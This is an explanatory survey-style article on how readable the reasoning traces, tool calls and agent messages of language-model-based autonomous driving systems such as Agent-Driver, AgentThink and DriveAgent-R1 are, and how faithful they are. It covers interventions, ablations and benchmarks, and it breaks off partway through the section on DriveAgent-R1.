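# Interpretability of autonomous driving pipelines built from language models, tools and multiple agents

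## What these driving systems are and what it means to inspect one

An autonomous driving system is the software that turns a vehicle's sensor readings into a planned path, and the path into steering, throttle and braking. Since about 2023, researchers have built versions in which a large language model (a neural network trained on large amounts of text and, in most driving work, images) helps make driving decisions. Some let the model call other programs, such as an object detector or a map lookup. Others split the job among several language models that exchange messages. A person can read much of what passes between the parts, and developers often present it as an explanation of why the car braked or turned.

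*Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability as the degree to which a human can understand a model's internal mechanisms. It distinguishes this from explainability, the capacity to give users a meaningful reason for an output after the fact. A driving system can be explainable without being interpretable. For example, a sentence on the dashboard screen may satisfy the passenger while an engineer with access to every log still cannot tell what made the car brake.

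### From separate modules to language models that call tools

The classical design splits driving into four steps, which *A Survey on Large Language Model-empowered Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes as perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception finds and tracks lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and people. Prediction estimates where the moving objects will go over the next few seconds. Planning picks the car's route, its behaviour (such as yielding or changing lanes) and finally its trajectory, a list of timed positions or waypoints. Control works the steering and pedals so that the vehicle follows the trajectory. Engineers call such a chain of components a pipeline, and they can inspect what each component passes to the next. But developers train the components separately, for different objectives, and the mismatches show up when the components have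 to work together.

An end-to-end system replaces the chain with one large neural network that maps raw sensor input to waypoints or control commands. The idea goes back to the 1980s, when a system named Autonomous Land Vehicle in a Neural Network mapped camera and laser input directly to steering. This approach loses less information between steps, but it also removes the intermediate outputs that people could inspect, and Zhu and colleagues list interpretability among its unsolved problems. Some systems are hybrids, such as UniAD, which keeps recognisable modules inside a network trained as a whole.

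Companies disagree about how far to move toward end-to-end systems. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of these systems. It also quotes a Waymo executive who says that end-to-end systems alone don't meet the company's safety bar at its scale of operation. Waymo is not a neutral judge, because it sells rides in cars of the other kind.

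A language model can be used in either design. A vision-language-action model (VLA) resembles the end-to-end network because a single model takes in camera images and text and produces both text and a driving action. A pipeline with tools is closer to the classical chain. Its language model issues tool calls, which are requests to run an external program and return the result. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey by NVIDIA researchers of 171 papers, lists planners, simulators, map queries and rule checkers among the programs these models call. Agent-Driver, an early example, queries detectors and maps before it plans, then checks the planned trajectory for collisions.

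An agent, in this field, is a language model, or one role given to it, that receives inputs, reasons and passes on an output. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Autonomous Driving Systems with Large Language Models*, sort systems with several agents by who talks to whom:

- One central agent directs the others, as in LanguageMPC, where it sends commands to every vehicle in a fleet.
- Agents of equal standing message each other directly.
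- Agents form layers. In AD-H a planner agent issues mid-level commands, and a lightweight controller agent turns them into control signals.
- All agents write to and read from a shared pool of messages.

The agents do not have to run in the same car. EC-Drive puts a small agent on the vehicle for ordinary driving and uploads anomalies and low-confidence cases to a larger agent in the cloud. Wu and colleagues give practical reasons for using multiple agents. One car's sensors miss what a building or another vehicle hides, a lone agent cannot negotiate a merge, and a model with billions of parameters strains an onboard computer.

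### A stopped truck and a cyclist

In this example, a car is travelling at about 30 km/h on a two-lane street. A delivery truck has stopped 25 metres ahead in the same lane. A cyclist behind the truck, half hidden from the car's cameras, is about to cross the road from the kerb. If the car pulls out to pass the truck, its path and the cyclist's will meet. The table gives one example of each kind of intermediate output, meaning anything readable that a component produces before the final driving action. The values are illustrative.

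| Intermediate output | Possible content in this scene |
|---|---|
| Detection | Truck, 25 m ahead, speed 0. Cyclist, 33 m ahead, confidence 0.4 |
| Prediction | Cyclist enters the left lane within 3 seconds |
| Tool call and result | Call: check the path "pass on the left" for collisions. Result: conflict with cyclist at 4 seconds |
| Message from another agent | From an oncoming car: "Cyclist crossing at the stopped truck" |
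| Chain of thought (reasoning text before the action) | "The truck has stopped. A cyclist may come out from behind it. Slow down and wait." |
| Meta-action (a coarse decision in words) | "Decelerate" |
| Trajectory | 8, 14 and 18 m along the lane after 1, 2 and 3 seconds |

A trace is the ordered record of all this for one decision. Every entry depends on earlier ones, so an early mistake can affect later entries even when the text reads sensibly. If the detector had missed the cyclist, the reasoning text might have been just as fluent and ended in "pass on the left". Tool calls and messages can also fail. Tang and colleagues mention calls that return late or that the model makes in the wrong context, and messages that go missing or come from an attacker.

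Which component uses an output, and in what form, also matters. Suppose the cyclist's position appears as "33 m ahead" in a sentence. If the language model only reads the sentence and continues reasoning, Tang and colleagues class the output as language. If software parses the number into a box that the planner must steer around, they class it as spatial. The parsed box is easier to inspect because the planner's code shows how the planner uses the number.

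### What an inspector wants to know

Three questions recur in the rest of the subject: what the system exposes, whether the exposed output determines the action, and whether an outsider can check this afterwards.

The amount of reasoning available to inspect varies, even within a single drive. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) describes Alpamayo 2 Edge, a driving model that saves computing time on routine stretches by generating reasoning only when needed. A trace from such a stretch could contain a trajectory but no reasoning.

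A driving system may produce a lot of readable output that has little effect on how it drives. Tang and colleagues point out that a planner may ignore a correct description of the scene, or rely on a wrong one and produce a dangerous path. They therefore want researchers to test separately whether the output fits the scene and whether the action depends on that output.

Outsiders such as crash investigators and regulators were not present when the car made its decision. Raza and colleagues use "auditability" to mean a system's support for verification and accountability, and they list logs, records of where data came from, and replay as ways to provide it. Without these, outsiders have to trust the developer's explanation of why the car stopped for the cyclist, even if the developer knows the exact reason.

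Three adjectives help to keep the second question straight. Take the explanation "slowing because a cyclist may come out from behind the truck".

An explanation is *plausible* if it sounds like a good reason to a human. This one is plausible, and it would still be plausible if the network had slowed only because a large object filled the lane and the cyclist had made no difference.

An explanation is *consistent* if the stated manoeuvre matches the trajectory. The waypoints in the table lie 8, 14 and 18 metres along the lane, so the car covers 8 metres in the first second, 6 in the next and 4 in the last. It is slowing, which matches the explanation. The explanation "passing on the left" would be inconsistent with this trajectory. Anyone with the trajectory can run this check, but a match does not show that the explanation caused anything.

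An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the decision. Establishing this usually takes an intervention, which means changing one input or intermediate output, holding the rest fixed and measuring how the decision changes. Here a tester could replace the cyclist in the reasoning text with "the road beyond the truck is clear", leave the camera images alone and run the action part again. If the car now pulls out, the words about the cyclist had some influence on the decision, but if it brakes exactly as before, they probably had none.

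As a control, Tang and colleagues add that changing irrelevant text, such as the colour of the truck, should not change the action. They also require the edited text to describe a possible scene, since a model's response to nonsense reveals little about its normal operation. Testers, they add, should look for change at the right level. An edit to a sentence about yielding should change whether the car yields, but it need not move each waypoint by a predictable amount. They ran no interventions themselves and make no claim about which kind of intermediate output is the most faithful.

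A faithful explanation can still be a bad one. For example, "Slowing because of a shadow on the road" might be accurate, but it would alarm a passenger.

### Where the text sits in the wiring

Before anyone runs a test, the layout of the system already limits what its text could be doing. There are three basic layouts:

```
Text passed to the action
    cameras -> text -> trajectory

Text alongside the action
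    cameras -> shared features -> text
               shared features -> trajectory

Text after the action
    cameras -> trajectory -> text
```

Deleting the cyclist from the text can change the trajectory if the system uses the text to choose its action. If the system instead produces text and trajectory separately from shared features (the internal numbers into which a network converts its images), the edit cannot affect the trajectory. The two may still agree most of the time because they draw on the same features, so a high rate of consistency is weak evidence that the text influences the driving. If the text comes last, the path is already fixed, so the text may be an accurate guess at the cause but cannot have been the cause. Tang and colleagues call the danger post-hoc rationalization, where the text looks like reasoning although a separate planner or action module produced the path.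 *A Survey on Vision Language Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Jiang, 2025) describes the same range among VLAs, from "explanatory overlays" to agents built around reasoning.

Commercial systems rarely match one diagram exactly. Alpamayo 2 Super, a VLA with 34 billion parameters, returns a reasoning trace and a trajectory, and NVIDIA explains that a separate "action expert" converts the reasoning model's internal representations into the path. If those representations carry the camera features along with the reasoning, the action expert could plan a good path for the truck scene regardless of the text. Text generated before the trajectory and available to the action module can therefore influence the driving, but one still has to test whether it does. Experiments on several driving models have found that the link between the text and the driving is weak in many cases.

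Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which a fast encoder for camera, lidar and radar data and a slower vision-language model both feed a decoder that generates the trajectory. In Waymo's example, a vehicle ahead is on fire but the lanes around it are physically clear, and the vision-language model can contribute a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route. The components exchange information mainly as learned embeddings, which are lists of numbers that nobody can read directly. Waymo also has the model output objects and road elements in readable form, partly so that other software can check them.

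A separate validation layer then checks each proposed trajectory and can block it. If it does, an explanation of the proposed path will be wrong about the path the vehicle drove, unless the trace also records the block.

Tools can make it easier to see what determines a decision. If ordinary code discards every path for which the collision checker returns "conflict", the tool result determines that part of the decision, and an outsider can confirm this from the code and the log. If the result instead goes to the language model as text, it is open to the same doubts as any other text the model reads.

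### How testers score a path

The commonest score for a trajectory is the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance in metres between matching waypoints of two trajectories. With *n* waypoints, where *dᵢ* is the distance between the two positions at time *i*:

ADE = (*d₁* + *d₂* + … + *dₙ*) / *n*

Suppose a human driver in a recording slowed behind the truck and was 8, 14 and 18 metres along the lane after one, two and three seconds. One system plans to pass the truck instead, which takes it towards the cyclist. Its waypoints for the same times are 8 metres ahead, 14 metres ahead and 3 to the left, and 22 metres ahead and 3 to the left. Their distances from the human's positions are 0, 3 and 5 metres (the last because √(4² + 3²) = 5), so the ADE is 8/3, or about 2.7 metres. Another system plans to brake harder than the human did and wait well short of the truck, with waypoints 8,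 11 and 13 metres along the lane. Its distances are also 0, 3 and 5 metres, so it has the same ADE.

A variant, minADE, takes the lowest ADE among several candidate trajectories. NVIDIA uses it as a benchmark on its product page for Alpamayo. It is more lenient than ADE because it counts only the best candidate, and the car may drive a different one. ADE is better suited to another use, measuring how far an intervention moves a model's planned path. This compares the model's trajectories before and after the intervention, so it needs no human recording.

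Open-loop testing compares a plan with a recorded drive, so the recorded cyclist rides the same line whether the car waits or pulls out. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) likens this to "stepping into a video replay". In closed-loop testing, a simulator or a real car carries out the plan and the scene responds. The cyclist may brake, the next camera image shows the consequences, and a small error can grow over time. Closed-loop results are therefore more informative about safety, though Tang and colleagues caution that the results remain specific to the simulator and the set of scenarios. They also note that closed-loop benchmarks rarely check whether the reasoning was faithful. A system could complete every simulated route without a collision and still give wrong explanations for its driving.

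### What runs on public roads in late 2026

Language models run in cars on public roads, but mostly not in pipelines where a model calls tools or several agents exchange messages. Those pipelines are mostly research prototypes, and their published results come largely from recorded drives and simulators. Waymo's cars, which have travelled over 200 million driverless miles, use a vision-language model for "hints" about unusual scenes, but Waymo considers such models too slow for real-time control. Li Auto, a Chinese carmaker, has the largest deployment by number of cars. It began sending its VLA 2.0 to nearly a million users' cars on 10 September, according to Internet Info Agency's *Li Auto Launches Maha VLA 2.0 and OTA 8.6 on September 10* (2026), and scheduled version 2.5 to start rolling out in November (Li Auto, 2026). The company markets this as assisted driving. Wayve's cars have carried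 Uber passengers in London since 3 September with a safety driver, whom the law requires because the cars hold private-hire licences, as *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains. Their software is an end-to-end system, and Wayve (2026) lists LINGO, its work on explaining driving in language, separately under research. NVIDIA (2026) introduced Alpamayo in January as a set of teacher models from which developers could train smaller ones, rather than as software for the vehicle itself. The 2-billion-parameter Alpamayo 2 Edge, which followed on 10 November, is meant to run onboard, and NVIDIA is offering it to developers. SlashGear's *Nvidia Claims New AI Tech Brings 'Humanlike Thinking' To Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reported in January that the Mercedes-Benz CLA was planned to be the first car to use Alpamayo, as driver assistance.

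## Agent-Driver: a language model that queries detectors, maps and a collision checker

The tool-calling design goes back to Agent-Driver, which Mao, Ye and colleagues at the University of Southern California, Stanford and NVIDIA introduced in *A Language Agent for Autonomous Driving*, first posted in November 2023. In Agent-Driver, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 requests information about the scene from a set of conventional driving networks, receives it as text and writes out a trajectory. The system is a research prototype, and all the results below come from recorded drives. The group could not measure its response time accurately through OpenAI's API, so they left open whether it could drive in real time.

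### From sensor data to a path

Four neural networks sit between the sensors and the language model. One detects objects and draws boxes around them, one predicts where they will move, one estimates which places will be occupied and when, and one maps lanes and road edges. The language model never receives a camera image. It receives short texts that a library of functions produces from the networks' outputs. (The paper mentions more than 20 functions, and its appendix defines 20.)

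The model starts with the car's speed, acceleration and steering, its path over the last two seconds, and a goal such as "FORWARD". A script then prompts the model to decide whether it needs detections. If it outputs yes, the script lists the detection functions and the model selects which to call. The script does the same for predictions, occupancy and the map. Mao and colleagues relied on prompting alone for these choices, whereas later systems such as AgentThink and DriveAgent-R1 use a model trained to choose its vision tools.

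Next, the system searches its memory. One part of the memory is a short list of rules, such as keeping a safe distance from objects in front, which users can edit. The other part holds past scenes from the training data, each with the path that the human driver took. The search first gives every past scene a similarity score:

*S* = *Q* Λ *K*ᵀ

*Q* describes the car's present state, its goal and its recent path. Each row of *K* describes the same things for one past scene, Λ weights them, and *S* is the list of scores. The scores don't take other road users into account. The language model considers them afterwards, when it reads descriptions of the best-scoring scenes and picks the most similar one. It returns only the number of that scene, so the trace doesn't include its reason for the choice.

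The model then lists the objects that matter and their likely effects, and picks a high-level plan (a meta-action). Each plan pairs one of six behaviours with one of six speed changes, except "stop", which has no speed change, so there are 31 possible plans. Another copy of GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on human driving, turns all this into six waypoints half a second apart. Writing the path as text comes from *GPT-Driver* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2023), an earlier system by some of the same people. *GPT-Driver* notes that GPT-3.5 splits a coordinate such as 23.17 into "23", "." and "17", so it predicts the position first to the metre and then to the centimetre.

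Mao and colleagues call the last step self-reflection, although ordinary code does the work. The code places the car at each waypoint and looks for obstacles within a safety margin in the occupancy network's output. If it finds one, it searches for a new path that stays close to the language model's path but avoids occupied points. Each occupied point near a waypoint adds a penalty that grows as the distance *d* between them shrinks:

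penalty = λ / (σ√(2π)) × exp(−*d*² / 2σ²)

The constants λ and σ set how strong the push is and how far it reaches.

### A trace for the stopped truck

The table shows what Agent-Driver might record in the scene with the stopped truck and the half-hidden cyclist. The values are invented, but the function names come from the main text of the paper (the appendix has longer versions, such as `get_leading_object_detection`). Coordinates are in metres, with the sideways distance first and the forward distance second. The car is at (0, 0), and negative sideways values are to its left. The truck's coordinates mark its centre, and its rear is 25 metres ahead of the car.

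| Step | Trace entry | What a reader can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 30 km/h, goal FORWARD | The speed, from the car's other records |
| Detection | `get_leading_object()` returns: truck, id 0, position (0.0, 28.0), size (2.2, 6.0) | That a truck was there, from the camera images |
| Prediction | `get_pred_trajs_for_object(0)` returns: (0.0, 28.0) at all six time steps | That the truck stayed where it was, from the rest of the recording |
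| Occupancy | `get_occ_at_loc_time((-3.0, 28.0), 3.0)` returns: 0.1 | That the network gave this value, if someone saved its output |
| Map | `get_shoulders()` returns: left 5.0 m, right 1.5 m | The distances, from a map and the car's position |
| Memory | Past drive, score 0.75, path (0.0, 4.0) to (0.0, 17.5) | The score, by recalculating it, but not why the model preferred this drive |
| Key objects | Truck at (0.0, 28.0), in the car's way at 3 seconds | That a tool returned this truck, but not that the car slowed because of it |
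| High-level plan | MOVE FORWARD WITH A DECELERATION | That the plan matches the waypoints |
| Trajectory | (0.0, 4.1), (0.0, 8.0), (0.0, 11.3), (0.0, 14.0), (0.0, 16.2), (0.0, 18.0) | That the gaps shrink, so the car is slowing |
| Collision check | `collision_check` returns: no collision, path unchanged | The result, by running the code again on the saved occupancy data |

Every entry in this trace could be correct, and the cyclist is in none of them.

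### Results on nuScenes

Mao and colleagues ran open-loop tests on 6,019 held-out samples from nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 recorded driving scenes.

Agent-Driver's results were strong for 2023. Its planned waypoints at one, two and three seconds were on average 0.74 metres from the human driver's, compared with 0.84 metres for GPT-Driver and 1.03 metres for UniAD. Its average collision rate was 0.21%, compared with 0.44% for GPT-Driver and 0.31% for UniAD. The difference from UniAD is roughly six samples out of 6,019 at each time step. This scoring method counts only collisions with vehicles, not pedestrians. Under another method, which includes pedestrians and gives more weight to early waypoints, Agent-Driver had an average distance of 0.37 metres and a collision rate of 0.09%. Its nearest rival, VAD, had the same distance and a collision rate of 0.14%.

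### The record as evidence

Mao and colleagues print six of Agent-Driver's records beside camera images of the scenes to show that the system is interpretable. They argue that the whole decision process is "transparent and interpretable" because the system saves every message from the tools, the memory and the reasoning. They do not test whether the messages shaped the paths.

The printed records allow some checking, which is more than a single large network offers, and checking them reveals mistakes. In one record, the detection text lists object 4 as a car, but the prediction text lists it as a pedestrian. The object measures 1.96 by 4.76 metres, so it is presumably a car. The appendix also follows a slow-moving car through each step of one decision. The model queries the distances from its own car to the edges of the road and receives 7.5 and 4.0 metres. The text that later reaches the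 planner instead has the distances for two other cars, which no call in the printed record returned. Either a call is missing or the pages come from different runs.

Another mistake is in the prompt. Mao and colleagues give the model two sample answers to imitate. One names a car 45 metres ahead as the key object, but the input printed with that sample contains a pedestrian and no car. A model that imitates the sample could name objects that no tool had returned. A short program could catch such errors by comparing the objects in the reasoning with the tool results.

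The sample answers may also have little to do with why people brake. To avoid annotating the reasoning by hand, the GPT-Driver researchers extended the car's current speed and acceleration into a hypothetical path and labelled any object that overlapped it as notable. A geometric rule like this picks out objects that could matter but cannot identify which ones the human driver reacted to. The Agent-Driver paper describes its samples as human-annotated, but they use nearly the same stock phrase as the GPT-Driver labels, that an object is within the car's "safe zone" at a certain second. In the slow-car example, the model places a stationary car in the safe zone at half a second, when the two cars are almost 10 metres apart. The printed prompt does not give the zone's size, so a reader cannot check the statement.

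### Objects and details that never reach the text

The cyclist is missing from the truck trace because `get_leading_object` returns only the object directly ahead in the same lane. A reader cannot tell from the logged tool calls and results whether the detector missed the cyclist or the model never queried for it. Finding out requires the detector's own output.

A wider search might have found the cyclist. The appendix defines a function that returns all objects in front within a range of 20 by 40 metres, but the prompt given to the model states the range as 10 by 20 metres. One printed record lists a car almost 33 metres ahead among its results, which fits the larger range. Going by the prompt, a cyclist 33 metres away would be too far for the function to return.

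Mao and colleagues deliberately leave objects out of the model's input, arguing that human drivers attend to a few key objects and that detecting everything is wasteful. When they gave the model all the perception results, its input roughly doubled and the collision rate rose. Leaving objects out may well improve the driving, but it also removes the evidence a reader would need to judge the selection.

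For objects that do reach the text, the detection functions return only type, number, position and size. They omit the detector's confidence, so the text would look the same whether the detector had assigned the cyclist a confidence of 0.4 or was nearly certain. They also omit the direction an object faces, although Mao and colleagues attribute their published failures to errors in heading. When the detector misjudged the heading of a bus, Agent-Driver turned more cautiously than it should have, or accelerated where it would otherwise have slowed. Someone reading only the detection text could not have found this error, which presumably reached the planner through the predicted paths or the occupancy data.

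Readers can also misread the numbers that remain. The slow car's velocity appears as 0.92, with no unit. Its listed positions show that it moved 0.91 metres in the last half second, so the unit is apparently metres per half second. A reader who assumed metres per second would underestimate the car's speed by half.

### A past drive that may supply the answer

In the slow-car example, the retrieved scene had a car directly ahead and a stationary truck behind that car, both in the lane. The present scene had neither. It had a stationary car to the right and a moving one that was about to cross into the lane from the left. The forward distances in metres are:

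| Time (s) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved path | 0.98 | 1.87 | 2.40 | 2.64 | 2.76 | 2.86 |
| New path | 0.77 | 1.43 | 1.92 | 2.27 | 2.47 | 2.57 |

The sideways positions match to the centimetre at all six waypoints, and the ADE between the paths is about 0.35 metres. The reasoning text attributes the slowing to the two cars in the present scene and does not mention the past drive.

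This is suggestive, but the planner might have produced nearly the same path from the car's recent motion alone. The car was already braking, and the search selects past scenes in which the car was moving in a similar way. The new and retrieved paths also end closer together here, 0.3 metres apart, than in the six records printed beside images, where the gap is between 0.7 and 3.3 metres.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. They ran a simplified Agent-Driver with GPT-4o-mini on 2,000 nuScenes cases. The more the retrieved scene resembled the present one, the more the new path resembled the retrieved path. This correlation has the same weakness as the single example, because similar scenes call for similar driving anyway. But they also changed the contents of the memory. When they added noise to a memory of human drives,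 performance dropped within 500 cases. In another comparison, the agent stored its own plans for later use. Replacing those stored paths with the human drivers' paths, while retrieving the same scenes, immediately produced a gap in performance. The retrieved path therefore does influence the plan, at least in their version.

The size of the effect depends on what goes into the memory. Xiong and colleagues counted a plan as successful if its average error was below 2.5 metres. With a fixed memory of 180 human drives, 40.5% of plans succeeded. When the agent stored every plan it made, only 32.5% succeeded, because later plans copied earlier mistakes. When it stored only plans that matched the human path well enough, 50.9% succeeded. The original Agent-Driver filled its memory from human drives, which protects it from copying its own errors, but a reader could not tell from the reasoning text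 that the memory was built this way.

### A path that moves after the reasoning ends

The collision step can change a path after the model has finished explaining it. If the model chose "CHANGE LANE TO LEFT" to pass the truck and the optimiser then moved the waypoints back towards the right, the written plan would still describe passing. The step greatly lowers the collision rate, but the six records printed beside images contain no example of such a change, since all of them end with no collision and an unchanged path.

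The check also uses the occupancy data whether or not the language model retrieved it, so a cyclist in that data could change the path without appearing in the reasoning. The check covers only the six waypoints, the last of which is at three seconds. In the truck scene, the conflict with the cyclist comes at four seconds, so the check could find no collision in a plan to pass on the left.

This is still the easiest part of Agent-Driver to verify, because comparing the paths before and after the optimiser runs shows exactly what it changed.

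### What the ablations can show

An ablation removes a component and measures how performance changes. Mao and colleagues ran one for each main part of Agent-Driver, using 10% of the training data. They switched off the collision step while testing the other components, so the first row below is the baseline for the five that follow it.

| Version | Mean distance from human path (m) | Collision rate (%) |
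|---|---|---|
| All components except the collision step | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| Also without tool selection (all perception results go in) | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Also without the written rules | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| Also without past drives | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Also without the reasoning about key objects | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Also without the high-level plan | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| All components, with the collision step | 0.80 | 0.23 |

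The collision step helps most, cutting the collision rate by a third. Removing the reasoning about key objects raises the rate by 0.03 percentage points, or about two samples in 6,019 at each time step. Removing the written rules raises it by about one sample. Mao and colleagues conclude that all the components are necessary, but they give a single figure for each version, without repeated runs, and differences this small could be chance.

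Even a large and reliable difference would not explain a particular decision. The past drives lower the collision rate by 0.07 points, but they might do this by changing a handful of dangerous paths and leaving thousands unchanged, or by shifting almost every path a little. The average cannot show whether a past drive shaped the path behind the truck. A component could also influence every decision but have no average effect, because it improved half the paths and worsened the other half.

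When Mao and colleagues replaced some of the perception networks with those of other systems, the mean distance stayed between 0.72 and 0.74 metres. This raises the question of how much the scene description matters. They take the result as a sign that strong reasoning can compensate for differences in perception. The replacement networks may also have been about equally good, or most recorded paths may depend little on other road users. How the planner learned to drive made far more difference. The mean distance was 1.90 metres when it only saw examples in its prompt, against 0.74 metres after fine-tuning on human paths. Fine-tuning the reasoning step instead of prompting it changed the distance by only 0.02 metres.

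To explain one decision, a tester has to intervene on that decision. Agent-Driver suits this well because its planner receives only text. For the truck scene, the tester could save the planner's full input and run it several times to see how much the planned path varies when the input stays the same. The tester could then replace the retrieved path with one in which a driver pulled out around an obstacle and run the planner again. For another run, the tester could restore the original retrieved path and change the high-level plan to a constant speed. If replacing the retrieved path moves the planned waypoints by three metres and changing the high-level plan moves them by ten centimetres, the retrieved path influenced the decision much more than the high-level plan did.

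The result of deleting the truck from the list of key objects is harder to interpret, because the planner also receives the tool results, which still include the truck. If the path stays the same, the planner did not depend on the list entry, but it may still have slowed for the truck. To find out, the tester would have to delete the truck from the tool results as well.

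## AgentThink and DriveAgent-R1: models trained to choose their own vision tools

Agent-Driver's script offers its tools to the language model in a fixed order. Later groups trained models to pick a tool, read the result and then decide whether to call another. *AgentThink* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) did this for a model that answers questions about driving scenes, and *DriveAgent-R1* (Zheng, Mao and colleagues, 2025) did it for a model that plans the next eight seconds of driving. Their developers tested both research prototypes on recorded data, and neither controlled a car.

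A trained model may zoom in on a traffic light because the light matters to its decision, or because its training rewarded tool calls in general. To interpret a tool call in a trace, a reader therefore has to know what the training rewarded.

### How Qian and colleagues trained AgentThink

AgentThink starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. Its tools are modeled on Agent-Driver's library of detection, prediction, occupancy and map functions. Qian and colleagues added functions that work on a single camera image, including a cropping tool, a depth estimator and a detector for any object named in words.

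AgentThink uses GPT-4o to write training examples of reasoning with tools. Each step has five parts: a sub-question, a tool, an uncertainty flag, an answer and a choice to continue or conclude. In the scene with the stopped truck, the sub-question might be "Is anyone behind the truck?" If GPT-4o can answer from what it already has, it fills in the answer and sets the flag to false. Otherwise it sets the flag to true, leaves the answer blank and names a tool. A separate language model then checks the examples and discards those with factual or logical errors, leaving about 18,000.

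In the first training stage, supervised fine-tuning, AgentThink learns to imitate these examples. At first it trains only on the reasoning and the tool calls. Later the examples include the tool results, and the model learns to predict those too. Qian and colleagues intend this to teach the model what tools usually return, so that its reasoning fits the results. But a model that can predict tool results can also write a believable one in a trace without running the tool. A reader can rule this out only with a log from the program that runs the tools.

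Published accounts differ on when AgentThink's tools run. Qian and colleagues describe a model that calls them while it reasons. Chen, Jia and Zhong, who built a later system, write in *Drive by Hindsight and Foresight* (2026) that AgentThink receives tool outputs computed beforehand and answers in a single pass. The traces in the AgentThink paper have no timestamps, so they cannot show which account is right. A log that recorded the time of each call and each result could show this.

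The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. AgentThink uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same question. If answer *i* earns reward *rᵢ*, its advantage is

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The reward has three parts: one for the right final answer, one for reasoning steps that match a reference and follow from each other, and one for tool calls that have the right format and fit into the reasoning.

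Qian and colleagues sampled only two answers per question. With two, the formula gives the better and worse answers equal and opposite advantages of a fixed size, however small the gap between their rewards. If both answers are correct, a slight difference in how neatly the text mentions a tool can determine which one training reinforces.

### Scores for the tool calls themselves

Benchmarks for driving questions usually score the answer and the reasoning. Qian and colleagues added three scores for the use of tools, which a language model acting as judge assigns:

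- *Tool usage appropriateness* is high if the choice of tools is logical and each call supports a reasoning step.
- *Tool chain coherence* is high if the calls come in a clear and efficient order.
- *Perception-guided tool alignment* is high if the calls fit the camera images and the scene.

The table gives the results for four versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model. The overall score is the plain average of the other three.

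| Version | Appropriateness | Coherence | Alignment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that forces tool use, no training | 59.61 | 73.29 | 69.71 | 67.54 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 62.38 | 78.19 | 75.78 | 72.12 |
| GRPO only | 68.44 | 80.73 | 80.82 | 76.66 |
| AgentThink (both stages) | 70.92 | 82.16 | 84.25 | 79.11 |

Training clearly makes the tool use look more sensible to the judge, but all three scores measure only plausibility. A model could score well on all three by calling the depth estimator on the truck and mentioning the distance in the right place, even if it chose "decelerate" because of the car's speed alone. AgentThink's training also rewarded it for working tool outputs smoothly into the text, so the judge is partly scoring what the training optimised.

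The answers also improved. On DriveLMM-o1, a benchmark of questions about nuScenes scenes, AgentThink answered 71.35% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 37.81% for the untrained model. Its reasoning score rose from 51.77 to 79.68 out of 100. GPT-4o-mini assigns that score by comparing the model's reasoning with a reference explanation, so the score also measures how good the text looks.

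It is harder to say how much of this comes from the tools. A model with both training stages but no reward for tool use reached 64.58%, which suggests that the reward added almost seven points. However, Qian and colleagues note that they trained the models in this comparison for 8 epochs (passes through the data). The figure for AgentThink is the same as in their main results, where supervised fine-tuning ran for 20 epochs, so longer training may explain part of the gap.

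A second benchmark gives better evidence that tool results matter. DriveMLLM asks about positions and distances, such as which of two objects is further left. The untrained model averaged 44.72% over its eight tasks. The same model with a prompt that forced it to use tools averaged 57.18%, and AgentThink 56.96%. On these questions, then, access to tools was worth about 12 points, and learning when to call them added nothing to the average. (With one worked example in the prompt, AgentThink was slightly ahead, 61.21% to 60.52%.)

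### Tool results and guesses in the same trace

Qian and colleagues print a reasoning trace for the question of whether a pedestrian is in front of a bus. The tools place the pedestrian at [−5.45, 0.483, 13.422] and the bus at [17.394, −1.811, 39.696], where the third number is the distance ahead of the camera. The reasoning text instead uses −5.45 as the pedestrian's distance, which would put the pedestrian behind the camera. Its conclusion that the pedestrian is closer than the bus is still correct, because 13.422 is also less than 39.696.

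The trace is useful here because anyone reading it can see in seconds that the model misread the tool's result. The benchmark would still count the answer as correct, so accuracy alone is weak evidence that a model reasoned correctly.

In other traces, it is unclear what the tool returned. One calls `get_nearest_pedestrian_crossing`, a map function that returns the location of a crossing, but the text that follows describes a construction worker setting up barriers, which the function could not report. In another, the model runs a detector to find the state of a traffic light, then infers that the light is "likely red or yellow for pedestrians" because people are crossing, although that would suggest a green light for pedestrians. A third calls `get_traffic_light_status`, which is not in the tool library in the appendix.

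The figures, which may abbreviate the full records, mix tool results with the model's own guesses, and a reader can't tell them apart. A usable trace would store the tool's exact output in a separate field, copied from the program that produced it.

### DriveAgent-R1: two modes and four tools

DriveAgent-R1 outputs a driving plan, which makes it closer to driving than AgentThink. Zheng and colleagues, some of whom work at the carmaker Li Auto, built it on a model with 3 billion parameters. It takes the front camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command, and returns four meta-actions, one for every two seconds. Each meta-action combines a speed (accelerate, keep speed, decelerate or stop) with a direction (straight, left turn or right turn). For the stopped truck, a good sequence might be "decelerate, straight", "stop, straight", "stop, straight" and "accelerate, left turn", since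 the labels count a lane change as a turn.

The model begins each response with a marker that commits it to one of two modes. In text mode it reasons from the front image alone. In tool mode it can make up to three tool calls, and each result joins the history on which the next step depends:

*Hₖ* = *Hₖ₋₁* ⊕ *Tₖ* ⊕ *Iₖ*

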